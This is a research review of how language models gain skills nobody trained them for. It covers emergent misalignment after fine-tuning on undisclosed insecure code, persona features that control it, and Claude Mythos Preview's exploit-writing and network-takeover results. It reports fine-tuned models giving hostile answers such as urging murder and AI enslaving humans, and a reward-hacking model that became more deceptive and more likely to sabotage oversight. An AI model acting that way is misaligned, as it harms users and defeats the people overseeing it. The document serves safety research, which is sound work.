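The simplest alternative explanation is that the model learned the skill from incidental data, such as security manuals and the security fixes in any large collection of bug fixes. To test this, researchers could remove this material from both pretraining and later training, then see whether ordinary programming practice still improves the skill. If the improvement disappears, the incidental data explains it, but if most of it remains, the model must have learned the skill in some other way. Google's experiment with translated sentences in PaLM came close to this design.

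A model might also combine skills that it learned separately. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, give a counting argument for this. They treat each passage of text as requiring several basic skills, chosen at random from a large set. If there are 10,000 basic skills, the number of ways to choose four of them is

$$\binom{10{,}000}{4} \approx 4.2 \times 10^{14}$$

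or about 420 trillion. Llama 3.1 trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even if every token completed a combination that the model had not met before, the training data would cover less than 4% of the total. A model that is competent at 10% of the combinations must therefore have learned most of them without an example.

The argument depends on that condition, which Arora and Goyal use scaling laws to support. Part of a model's prediction error is unavoidable, because a writer could continue most sentences in several ways. The rest reflects what the model has failed to understand, and it falls by roughly half when the model and its training data both grow tenfold. Suppose a sentence says that councilmen refused demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". A model that can't tell who "they" are will make more errors in the text that follows, so reducing these errors requires learning to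 work out what such pronouns refer to. If texts combine skills at random, the theory implies that models get better at combinations of skills almost as fast as they get better at the individual skills.

Writing an exploit could be such a combination. It requires reading code, understanding how a computer arranges its memory, doing some arithmetic and planning several steps ahead, and all of these skills have other uses. But the theory concerns the average over random combinations, so it cannot predict whether a model will master any particular one. It also measures understanding with multiple-choice questions, and answering these is much easier than writing an exploit. Arora and Goyal note that skills tend to appear soonest on tasks that resemble the training text, and that the tasks models fail at usually look very different from it. One would also expect this if incidental data mattered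 a great deal.

If a model handles a new task by recombining skills it already has, it should fail while it lacks one of the component skills and succeed soon after it acquires the last of them, even if its training data never showed them together. Developers could check this by testing the components separately and seeing whether the weakest one limits performance on the combined task. If a model performed well on every component but still failed until it had seen examples of the complete task, recombination would be a poor explanation.

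The third possibility is that training teaches general working habits, such as making a plan, testing each step and trying again after a failure. These habits can greatly improve results without any new knowledge of the subject. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of finding a working exploit on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, a model that makes twenty has a chance of

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

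or 64%, provided that it can tell when it has succeeded. In hacking, it often can, because a working exploit gives access to something that was previously out of reach. Persistence might therefore look like a sudden gain in hacking skill.

NVIDIA's experiment with mid-training fits this explanation, because records of agents issuing commands and reading the results improved software repair more than extra code did. But habits are not always enough. A written description of a successful strategy did not help Claude Sonnet 4.6 with unfamiliar programming languages. To isolate the effect of habits, researchers could train a model on long tasks in an unrelated subject, such as planning journeys, and see whether its hacking improved by a similar amount. They could also test it on short security questions with no tools and only one attempt, where a better grasp of vulnerabilities should still raise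 the score but better habits should make little difference.

These explanations are compatible. Incidental data may supply the basic skills that a model later combines, and shared features may help it combine them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that fine-tuning reuses the functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, and training on mathematics strengthened an existing circuit for tracking objects in boxes.

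The most direct test of shared features would be to train two copies of a model to repair ordinary bugs, while preventing one copy from changing how it represents or uses the feature for vulnerabilities. If both became equally good at repair but only the unrestricted copy improved at writing exploits, the shared feature would be responsible for the difference. If both improved equally at writing exploits, that feature could not explain the improvement, and researchers would have to consider another shared feature or one of the rival explanations. Templeton, Wu, Kargaran and their colleagues all intervened in trained models, so they established that shared representations affect behaviour, but not that these representations cause training on one task to improve performance on another.

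## Insecure code: a narrow lesson with broad effects

Researchers have not yet tested whether a shared feature carries the effects of training from one task to another. They have come closest in a case that concerns a model's conduct, not its skill. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security vulnerability the answer didn't mention. For example, when a user asked for a function that copies a file, the code also gave everyone on the computer permission to change the copy. They first released the work in February 2025 and published it in 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

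The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests, as intended, but it also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. When a user said they were tired of their husband, it suggested hiring a killer. It also wrote that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with human values or with what the developers intended.

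### What the controls ruled out

Betley and colleagues trained three other kinds of model for comparison, and none of them showed similar behaviour:

- Some models trained on secure code in answer to the same sort of request. Fine-tuning on code, or fine-tuning in general, therefore does not explain the effect.
- Others trained on the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class on security. The flawed code is therefore not enough by itself.
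- A third group trained to comply with harmful requests, which is known as jailbreaking. These models helped users who asked for something harmful but did not become hostile to everyone else. The insecure-code model did the reverse, as it still refused most harmful requests.

The effect also does not depend on code. The researchers told a model to be evil, had it continue number sequences, and trained GPT-4o on its output without that instruction. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The trained model also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the format of the question resembled the training data.

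GPT-4o could already explain what a contract killer was and write a villain's lines in a story, so the training did not teach it a new skill. In their reply to the journal's referees, published as *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley and colleagues say they had changed what the models tended to do and saw no noticeable loss of ability or knowledge.

The case is still relevant to untargeted skills because training on a narrow task changed the model broadly. A developer who looked only at the training data would have expected a model that wrote bad Python. Skills may spread less easily than conduct, though. A model can change its conduct by using what it already knows differently, while a new skill may require knowledge it lacks.

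### Inferring a character from its code

Evans (2025), who supervised the project, offers an explanation in the talk *Emergent Misalignment*. A helpful assistant would rarely write undisclosed vulnerabilities, but a malicious one often would. Fine-tuning adjusts the model to make the training examples more probable, and making the assistant slightly more malicious does that.

A simple calculation shows why the user's request matters so much. Suppose someone is trying to work out an assistant's character from its answers. Each example changes the odds as follows:

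$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{example})}{P(\text{helpful} \mid \text{example})} = \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{helpful})} \times \frac{P(\text{example} \mid \text{malicious})}{P(\text{example} \mid \text{helpful})}$$

Suppose the chance of malice starts at one in a thousand, and a malicious assistant would write such flaws 80% of the time and a helpful one 5% of the time. Each example then multiplies the odds of malice by 16, and after three examples the chance of malice is about 80%. If the user asks for insecure code to teach a class, both kinds of assistant would supply it equally often, so each example multiplies the odds by 1 and leaves them unchanged.

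Fine-tuning does not literally perform this calculation, and GPT-4o still answered most questions normally after 6,000 examples. One referee also doubted that the model infers anything about intent. A mention of teaching may just be a strong harmless cue that keeps the model's behaviour normal.

Evans's explanation also has a gap, because an assistant that was malicious only when writing code would fit the examples just as well. Evans answers that nothing in the training data favours good behaviour elsewhere, so nothing prevents the general change. According to later work described in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the general change is also easier to learn than one confined to the task, because it is more stable and gives a lower loss.

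### Persona features

If fine-tuning makes an assistant's character more malicious, that should leave some trace inside the model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for one in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder to divide GPT-4o's activity into 2.1 million features, then compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and adjusted each one to see whether the model's answers changed.

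Ten features had the strongest control over misalignment. The most powerful, which the team named "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Several others responded to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. Turning up the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and turning it down in the misaligned models reduced the misalignment. The researchers limited the strength of these changes so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. The increase in the toxic persona feature's activity was also enough on its own to distinguish every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

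The team then varied the share of bad examples in the training data. Misaligned answers appeared when 75% of the code was insecure, or when 25% of the health advice was wrong. But the toxic persona feature was substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were bad and the models still scored zero for misalignment. A developer monitoring the feature would have seen a warning sign that was absent from the ordinary test results.

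Reinforcement learning also produced misalignment. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, for insecure code or incorrect advice. A reward is a number, with no malicious text to imitate, so the team suggested that training drew on something the model already represented. The model sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

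Wang and colleagues turned these features up and down only in finished models. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues suppressed internal concepts linked to misalignment while fine-tuning two open models. Schreiber and Goldstein report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that this reduced misalignment about tenfold and balanced alignment with performance on the training task better than their own method did. This is good evidence that shared features can spread the effects of narrow training, at least for conduct. Nobody in this line of work has run the same experiment on a skill such as writing exploits.

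### Do separately trained models change in the same way?

Soligo and colleagues (2025) compared models that had become misaligned after training on different sets of bad advice. For each model, they averaged its internal activity over misaligned answers and over aligned answers, and took the difference as a "misalignment direction". The directions from different models were very similar, mostly with a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Removing the direction from a model's activity reduced its misaligned answers.

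Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that this agreement does not extend to insecure code. In versions of Olmo, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77. The directions for medical advice and insecure code had one of −0.04. The researchers then tried removing each direction from the model trained on medical advice:

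| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| The model's own | 1.3% |
| The insecure-code model's | 15.3% |

Removing the wrong direction more than tripled the problem. Wang and colleagues had seen a milder version of the same difference in GPT-4o. The toxic persona feature rose after every kind of bad training, but insecure code produced the most distinctive overall pattern of features. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violated privacy, while those trained on bad advice gave users harmful recommendations, so "evil" is evidently too simple a description of what these models have in common.

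Li and colleagues also doubt that the models adopt a general evil persona. They found that misalignment after fine-tuning was strongest on questions that the original model represented similarly to the training data, but they found no consistent pattern of this kind when they simply instructed models to be evil. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) defends the persona explanation. It identifies a small group of persona directions before any misaligned model exists, so the directions cannot merely describe the result of the training. The two findings are compatible if fine-tuning strengthens a persona the model already represents, but mainly in contexts that resemble the training data.

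*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes another explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, since models that started out better aligned deteriorated more. However, erosion can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o without safety training as in the safety-trained version, and Betley and colleagues found misalignment in a model straight from pretraining.

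### When the effect is weak or absent

The 20% figure depends heavily on the model and the questions. Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions after seeing that these produced interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. A referee pointed out that every other model in the original work scored about 3% or less on those 48 questions.

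| Model | Training data | Questions | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | Eight selected | 20% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 48 fixed in advance | 6% |
| GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model | Insecure code | Eight selected | about 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Insecure code | Eight selected | under 10% |

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each, and tested them on 240 unfinished sentences. Only two models were significantly worse after insecure code in both runs, and three more were worse in one. The two that were worse in both runs were among the largest, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters. But training on reckless medical advice affected all 12 models, including the smaller ones, and Wang and colleagues cite a 14-billion-parameter model that reached 40% in other work.

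Insecure code therefore seems to be a fairly weak trigger, possibly because of its format. When Li and colleagues presented the same content as code instead of advice, the misalignment rate fell by about half on average. Questions to a chatbot look more like requests for advice than requests for code.

It may also be possible to teach the narrow task without the broad effect. In five of the seven runs where Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment, stopping training before it appeared would have kept at least 90% of the improvement at the task. Betley and colleagues had concluded from one Qwen model that stopping early would not work, because more sensitive measurements showed the secure and insecure versions diverging after about 40 steps, while the model was still improving at its task. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as safe if it was not significantly worse than its secure counterpart,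 a test that could miss a small change. That possibility is worth taking seriously because the toxic persona feature rose before any bad answers appeared.

Wang and colleagues found the effect easy to reverse. Training the misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code left 0.1% of its answers misaligned, while 120 examples of correct health advice left 0.5%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) urges caution about such results. The models in that study also recovered almost at once, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were matched, training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

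A low score after such a repair may also be misleading. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, cite evidence that some remedies only hide the behaviour, which returns when a prompt contains the right trigger. They also tested eight open models on 13 sets of training data and found that models that misbehaved at nearly the same overall rate could do so in very different ways.

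### Could anyone have predicted it?

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident. Before publishing, they surveyed other researchers to see whether the results were predictable. According to their description, reprinted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025), participants read a long list of possible experiments and outcomes, with the real ones mixed in, and rated how surprising each would be. The participants found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

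This is stronger evidence than the absence of a published prediction. People may fail to predict something only because the question never came up, but these researchers considered the outcome and still thought it unlikely. However, ratings of surprise don't measure probability. Someone might find a result highly surprising and still give it a 5% chance, which could be enough to justify a small test.

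The referees disagreed about how surprising the result was. One called the step from insecure code to hatred of humanity "very surprising". Another thought it followed from a 2024 finding that a single internal direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, which would make it easy for narrow training to remove refusal in general. Betley and colleagues replied that their model still refused such requests, as the comparison with jailbroken models had shown. The second referee also already knew the result when judging how surprising it was. In the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the researchers say that, as far as they know, nobody had predicted this type of behaviour.

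After the insecure-code result was published, developers could foresee this kind of effect. Within months, other teams were deliberately producing it by training models on bad advice about medicine, money and sport. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), for example, models trained on these three subjects gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of prompts on other subjects. A developer who now fine-tunes a model on harmful examples has good reason to test its behaviour on other subjects too.

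The level is still hard to predict, but there has been some progress. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that, in an artificial set of tasks, misalignment spread further from tasks the original model had learned well. Li and colleagues could predict which questions would draw the worst answers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's representation of each question was from the average representation of the training prompts. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less harmful for questions that were further away, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. That figure comes from the best-performing layer of each model and from scores averaged over groups of up to 20 questions, so predictions for single questions would be less accurate.

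This method ranks questions by risk, but a developer still has to decide which behaviour to look for. Wang and colleagues also examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming problems. It scored zero on their main test of misalignment, but it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. A developer who ran only the test designed for the known effect would have found nothing wrong.

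## Claude Mythos Preview: hacking skill attributed to general progress in coding

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not release to the public, largely because the model was so good at hacking. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to the model to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

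Carlini and colleagues, who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic, wrote of its hacking skill, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed the skill to general improvements in the model's coding, reasoning and ability to work for a long time without help. They added that the improvements that made the model better at repairing vulnerabilities also made it better at exploiting them. If they are right, a developer who only wants to improve a model's programming may also improve its hacking.

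### From two exploits to 181

The best-known measurement uses Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had found vulnerabilities in the component that runs programs in web pages, and Mozilla had fixed them. Anthropic then asked its models to write working exploits for the version without the fixes. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 attempts.

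Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's testing, reports that the formal version of this test had 250 trials, which would make the success rate about 72%. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage when an attacker takes over one part of a program, so these exploits would not have been enough to break into an ordinary user's computer. Nearly all the successes relied on the same two bugs, which the model picked out whichever crash it started from. The figure of 181 therefore measures how reliably the model exploited a few bugs, not how many it could exploit. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. It could exploit four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and unreliably.

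In another test, the models had to find the flaws themselves. Google's OSS-Fuzz project continually feeds random inputs to open-source programs to see whether they crash. Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into these programs and graded the worst crash they caused, from 1 for a basic crash to 5 for full control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached grade 1 in at least 150 cases and grade 2 in about 100, but grade 3 only once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at grades 1 and 2 and a handful at grades 3 and 4. It reached grade 5 on ten programs, all of which had every available patch installed.

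A model can do well on old vulnerabilities by remembering what people have published about them. When Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on known flaws in Linux, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs. They therefore put more weight on zero-days, vulnerabilities that nobody has reported yet. The model found a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search that found it consisted of about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000 in total.

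### What outsiders measured

Britain's AI Security Institute gave Mythos Preview expert-level capture-the-flag problems, which no model could solve before April 2025, and it succeeded 73% of the time. The Institute also tested it on a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the Institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

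The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The Institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended systems once someone had given it network access.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on two newer tests from university researchers. ExploitBench uses 41 repaired flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome, with its usual defences switched on. Mythos Preview gained full control through 21 of them, and no other model did so through any of them with the same software and limits. ExploitGym has 898 flaws in a wider range of programs, with the defences switched off. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them in the intended way within two hours each, and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Anthropic ran its own models on both tests, but the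 creators of ExploitBench checked the results and transcripts.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combined about fifteen security tests, most of which measure exploitation, into a single score. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the best scores rise along a roughly straight line from early 2025. Mythos Preview is about 7 months ahead of that line (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had argued that the two models were equally good at hacking. Epoch AI attributed this view partly to tests of an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and partly to tests so easy that both models scored close to the maximum.

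### Doubts about finding flaws

It is less certain that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of credit for using the model, and organisations might have found many of the same flaws by spending that much on an older model.

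The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic showcased. However, recognising a flaw in a given piece of code is easier than finding it in a large program.

The other objection is based on results from curl, one of the most heavily audited code libraries in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools had. Curl is only one project, and perhaps it had few flaws left to find. Epoch AI still took the result as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities. It thinks Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in judging which flaws were serious and raising fewer false alarms, partly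 because a model that can write an exploit can check that a flaw is real.

Anthropic's own later comparison fits this view. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, includes fresh results for Mythos Preview and for Claude Opus 4.8, a public model that came out after it:

| Task | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 78.1% | 83.1% |
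| Find a flaw that crashes an OSS-Fuzz program | 61.5% | 76.7% |
| Take full control of an OSS-Fuzz program | none | 12 programs |
| Write a working Firefox exploit | 8.8% | 70.8% |

Although the models were fairly close at finding flaws, they differed widely in how well they exploited them. Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of Firefox but seldom turned it into a complete exploit. Any explanation of Mythos Preview's skill therefore has to account mainly for its ability to exploit flaws.

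### What "explicitly" leaves open

Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (October 2025) had already described its models' hacking skills in similar terms, calling Claude's success at capture-the-flag problems one of the "byproducts" of developing generally useful assistants. But Anthropic also said it no longer wanted to rely on general progress. It had assigned a small team to make Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities and at testing simulated systems for weaknesses. The team avoided work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation and malware.

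Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Sonnet 4.5 credited the model's security results both to better coding and reasoning and to "targeted enhancements". One area the company had focused on, basic penetration testing, is itself a form of authorised attack. Anthropic acknowledged that many of the skills defenders need are similar or identical to those attackers use.

This work seems to have continued. In *Research Engineer*, a job advertisement online by January 2026, Anthropic sought someone for its "Cybersecurity RL" (reinforcement learning) team. The engineer would build training tasks in secure coding, vulnerability repair and other defensive work, and add them to the training of production models. The advertisement does not name those models, so it does not show whether any of these tasks were used to train Mythos Preview.

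The description of training in Claude Mythos Preview's system card neither mentions security material nor rules it out. Anthropic describes the training data in one general paragraph, as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text from other models. It then mentions "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" to produce an assistant with the intended values, but does not list the reinforcement learning tasks.

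Anthropic's April statement could mean that it never rewarded the model for writing exploits or, more broadly, that it gave the model no security training at all. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* took the broader reading. The wording favours the narrower one, because "these capabilities" comes directly after the exploitation results. Anthropic used broader wording for a later model, Claude Opus 5, which it called "not specifically trained for cyber tasks". The narrower reading also fits the company's record better. The broader one would require Anthropic to have left its security team's work out of its most capable model, and nothing it has published suggests that it did.

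A skill that nobody "explicitly trained" may be absent from the training data, learned from incidental data, close to a skill that developers targeted, or targeted under another name. Hacking is very unlikely to have been absent from Claude Mythos Preview's training data. The model could refer to published exploit walkthroughs, so the data almost certainly included some.

Incidental data must therefore explain part of the skill. According to Carlini and colleagues, writing an exploit mostly means linking well-understood techniques, even when the vulnerability and the way of linking them are new. The model could have learned the techniques from public text and the linking from general practice at long programming jobs. It would then be recombining separately learned skills, as in Arora and Goyal's theory. Mythos Preview also carried out an approach that Seunghyun Lee, one of the creators of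 ExploitBench, knew of no public information about. Lee had once discussed it with another specialist, and they had quickly dismissed it as too complex.

Deliberate training in a related skill probably contributed too. Anthropic had certainly worked on programming, and it had a team working on vulnerability repair. It is unknown whether Anthropic also trained for exploitation under another name. Its private datasets could include capture-the-flag exercises, as some published training sets do, but there is no evidence of this. Most likely, Mythos Preview learned the techniques from incidental data and learned to apply them by practicing programming and perhaps defensive security.

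### Where repair and attack part

To repair or exploit a vulnerability, a model must first notice it and then find an input that triggers it. When repairing, the model needs that input to check that the flaw is gone. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, advise developers to give a repairing model one tool that tries to trigger the original bug again and another that checks whether the program still works as intended. A model that practises with such tools also gets a lot of practice at triggering bugs.

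After that, a repairer has to remove the flaw without changing anything else, which requires working out what the original programmer intended. In 2025 Anthropic considered repairing a flaw harder than finding it. It judged only 15% of Sonnet 4.5's repairs to be equivalent to the human ones, though some of the others may also have been correct. An attacker can ignore the programmer's intentions but has to turn a crash into control, usually in spite of defences designed to prevent it. Even Mythos Preview sometimes failed at this. For example, it found a serious flaw in software that keeps a cloud service's customers separate from one another, but could not produce a working exploit.

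Opus 4.6 was good at finding and fixing vulnerabilities but almost never managed to exploit them, so skill at repair is clearly not enough for attack. This seems to count against Anthropic's explanation that the same improvements help with both. If they did, exploitation should not have lagged so far behind and then improved so much within a single generation.

One possible answer is that an exploit takes more steps. Suppose that finding a flaw takes three steps and exploiting it takes twenty, and that the model has to get every step right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, its chances of finding and exploiting the flaw are

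$$0.8^3 \approx 0.51 \qquad 0.8^{20} \approx 0.01$$

If its reliability at every step rises to 98%, they become

$$0.98^3 \approx 0.94 \qquad 0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

The chance of finding the flaw has almost doubled, while the chance of exploiting it has risen nearly sixtyfold. These numbers are invented, and a real agent can go back and correct its mistakes, but they illustrate how a general gain in reliability could make a model somewhat better at finding flaws and far better at exploiting them. The AI Security Institute's results show a similar pattern. The average number of completed steps rose from 16 to 22, while complete takeovers rose from none to three in ten attempts.

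This makes Anthropic's explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it. Secretly training a model on exploits would also make it more reliable at each step and produce much the same scores.

### No experiment isolates the cause

Anthropic has not published an experiment that could distinguish between these possibilities. Mythos Preview differed from Opus 4.6 in many ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. A proper test would be to train two copies of a model identically, except for leaving security tasks out of one copy's training, and then compare their exploits. This would be extremely expensive at the scale of Mythos Preview, but Anthropic could try it on smaller models that were still capable enough to write some exploits.

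The best support for Anthropic's explanation is that the model also improved at many other things. If it had improved sharply only in security, special training would be the obvious explanation. Anthropic combines the results of hundreds of tests, most of them internal, into one general score for each model. In the period leading up to Mythos Preview, this score rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the comparison starts.

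The evidence has limits. The margin of error for Mythos Preview's general score is large because few of the tests were hard enough for it. More importantly, Anthropic attributes the faster progress to particular research advances by its staff but keeps the details secret. It gave outside reviewers more information, but they were examining whether AI had sped up the research, not where the hacking skill came from. "General improvements" therefore describes what got better, but not what the researchers changed or whether that change favoured the long, checkable tasks that hacking consists of.

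### What Anthropic had published beforehand

This kind of capability was foreseeable. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025), published 13 months before the announcement, described "early warning" signs of rapid progress. Within a year, Claude had improved from a high-school to an undergraduate level at capture-the-flag exercises. On Cybench, a harder set of such problems, the newest model solved about a third within five attempts, up from about 5% a year earlier.

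Claude still lagged behind human experts and could not break into a realistic network of about 50 computers by itself. It could do so with tools that security researchers had built for it, and Anthropic expected that models with better reasoning might soon manage without some of that help. This forecast, made long before Mythos Preview, was right about the direction of progress. By October 2025, Anthropic was calling the moment an inflection point for AI in security. In the same post that attributes Mythos Preview's skills to general progress, Carlini and colleagues wrote that it should be no surprise that models are getting much better at writing exploits. Mythos Preview may well have learned to hack without being trained specifically for it, but this kind of skill was not unexpected.

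The level of Mythos Preview's hacking skill was much harder to foresee. On 6 March 2026, a month before the announcement, Ben Asher and colleagues reported that Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them highly serious. It had also produced two successful exploits, which they called crude, at a cost of about $4,000 in computing. Nothing in those figures implied that the next model would succeed about 72% of the time. Anthropic's preparations suggest that it was surprised too. Mythos Preview came close to the maximum score on most of the company's security tests, and Cheng, Lucas and colleagues recall that no public test of exploitation was hard enough when they first assessed the model. A developer who had expected such a strong model would probably have had harder tests ready.

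The March post is good evidence of what Anthropic knew before the announcement, but not of what anyone could have predicted before training. Ben Asher and colleagues thought it unlikely that the gap between finding and exploiting vulnerabilities would "last very long", and a month later it had largely closed. However, Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, ten days before the post appeared, and several of its authors also worked on the April assessment. They may have been describing something they had already begun to see.

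Epoch AI's trend gives a rough idea of what an outsider could have predicted. If Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend, the line would have reached its level in about November 2026, with a 90% interval of July 2026 to May 2027, so someone who had extended the line would have been wrong by only months. But nobody could have drawn exactly this line in advance, because Epoch AI calculated it afterwards, and two of the tests that contributed most to Mythos Preview's lead, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, came out only after the model's announcement.

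## Leaving hacking out of training: Claude Opus and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In 2026, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI both tried to leave hacking out of the training of commercial models. This allows a rough test of whether models hack by using representations that also serve ordinary programming. If they do, removing only the security material from training should weaken the skill without eliminating it. If they learn hacking mainly from that material, most of the skill should disappear.

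A partial loss of hacking skill would only weakly support shared representations, because the remaining skill could also come from security texts left in the pretraining data or from general working habits such as persistence. A nearly total loss would be more informative, since it would suggest that neither shared representations nor such habits can produce much hacking skill without examples of hacking.

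### Anthropic's public models

While training Claude Opus 4.7, a public model that followed Mythos Preview, Anthropic experimented with selectively reducing the model's hacking skills. Outsiders cannot tell how well this worked because they have no scores for a copy trained without it. Anthropic said it did not train the next model, Opus 4.8, on cyber tasks, its term for hacking and related security work. It ranked both models far below Claude Mythos 5, its restricted June 2026 model, on these tasks.

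Opus 5 followed in July. Anthropic wrote that it "did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks" and that any cybersecurity skill the model had probably came from general improvements. This statement is broader than the one about Mythos Preview, which might have covered only exploits. It implies that Anthropic also left out the kind of defensive exercises its security team had been hired to build. The training could still have included incidental security data, or ordinary programming tasks that happened to involve a security flaw.

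Anthropic tested the models with their safeguards switched off:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw that crashes an OSS-Fuzz program | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Take full control of an OSS-Fuzz program | none | 4 programs | 13 programs |
| Gain at least partial control of Firefox | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Write a working Firefox exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
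| Write a complete exploit in ExploitBench (410 attempts) | 2 | 99 | 132 |

The 38.5% figure is uncertain. An earlier Anthropic system card reported that Opus 4.8 scored 61.5% at finding flaws in OSS-Fuzz programs. The two figures add up to exactly 100%, so one of them may be the failure rate, reported by mistake.

Opus 5 was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. In the Firefox results, the difference appeared after a model had gained at least partial control. From there, Opus 5 completed the exploit 60% of the time, compared with 98% for Mythos 5 and 13% for Opus 4.8.

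SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic presented this gap as the intended result of not training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. That may be right, but the comparison is not a controlled experiment. Mythos 5 could be ahead because of security training, greater general ability or both. Anthropic called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had ever trained, but Opus 5 scored about as well or better on many general tests, so general ability does not obviously explain why Opus 5 finished so many fewer exploits. Outsiders can't settle the question without knowing how much security practice Mythos 5 had, if any, and Anthropic's statement about Opus 5 does not include that information.

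The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is more useful evidence about untargeted skills. Anthropic says it trained neither model on cyber tasks, yet Opus 4.8 wrote 2 complete exploits in ExploitBench and Opus 5 wrote 99. Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model that Anthropic also did not optimise for such work, wrote none. A developer therefore can't infer much about how well a model hacks just from the fact that nobody trained it to.

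If the statements about training are accurate, these results support Anthropic's view that general progress can make models much better at exploitation. However, Anthropic tried to suppress hacking skills in Opus 4.7. If that worked and Opus 4.8 inherited the effect, part of Opus 5's improvement could be a recovery of suppressed skills.

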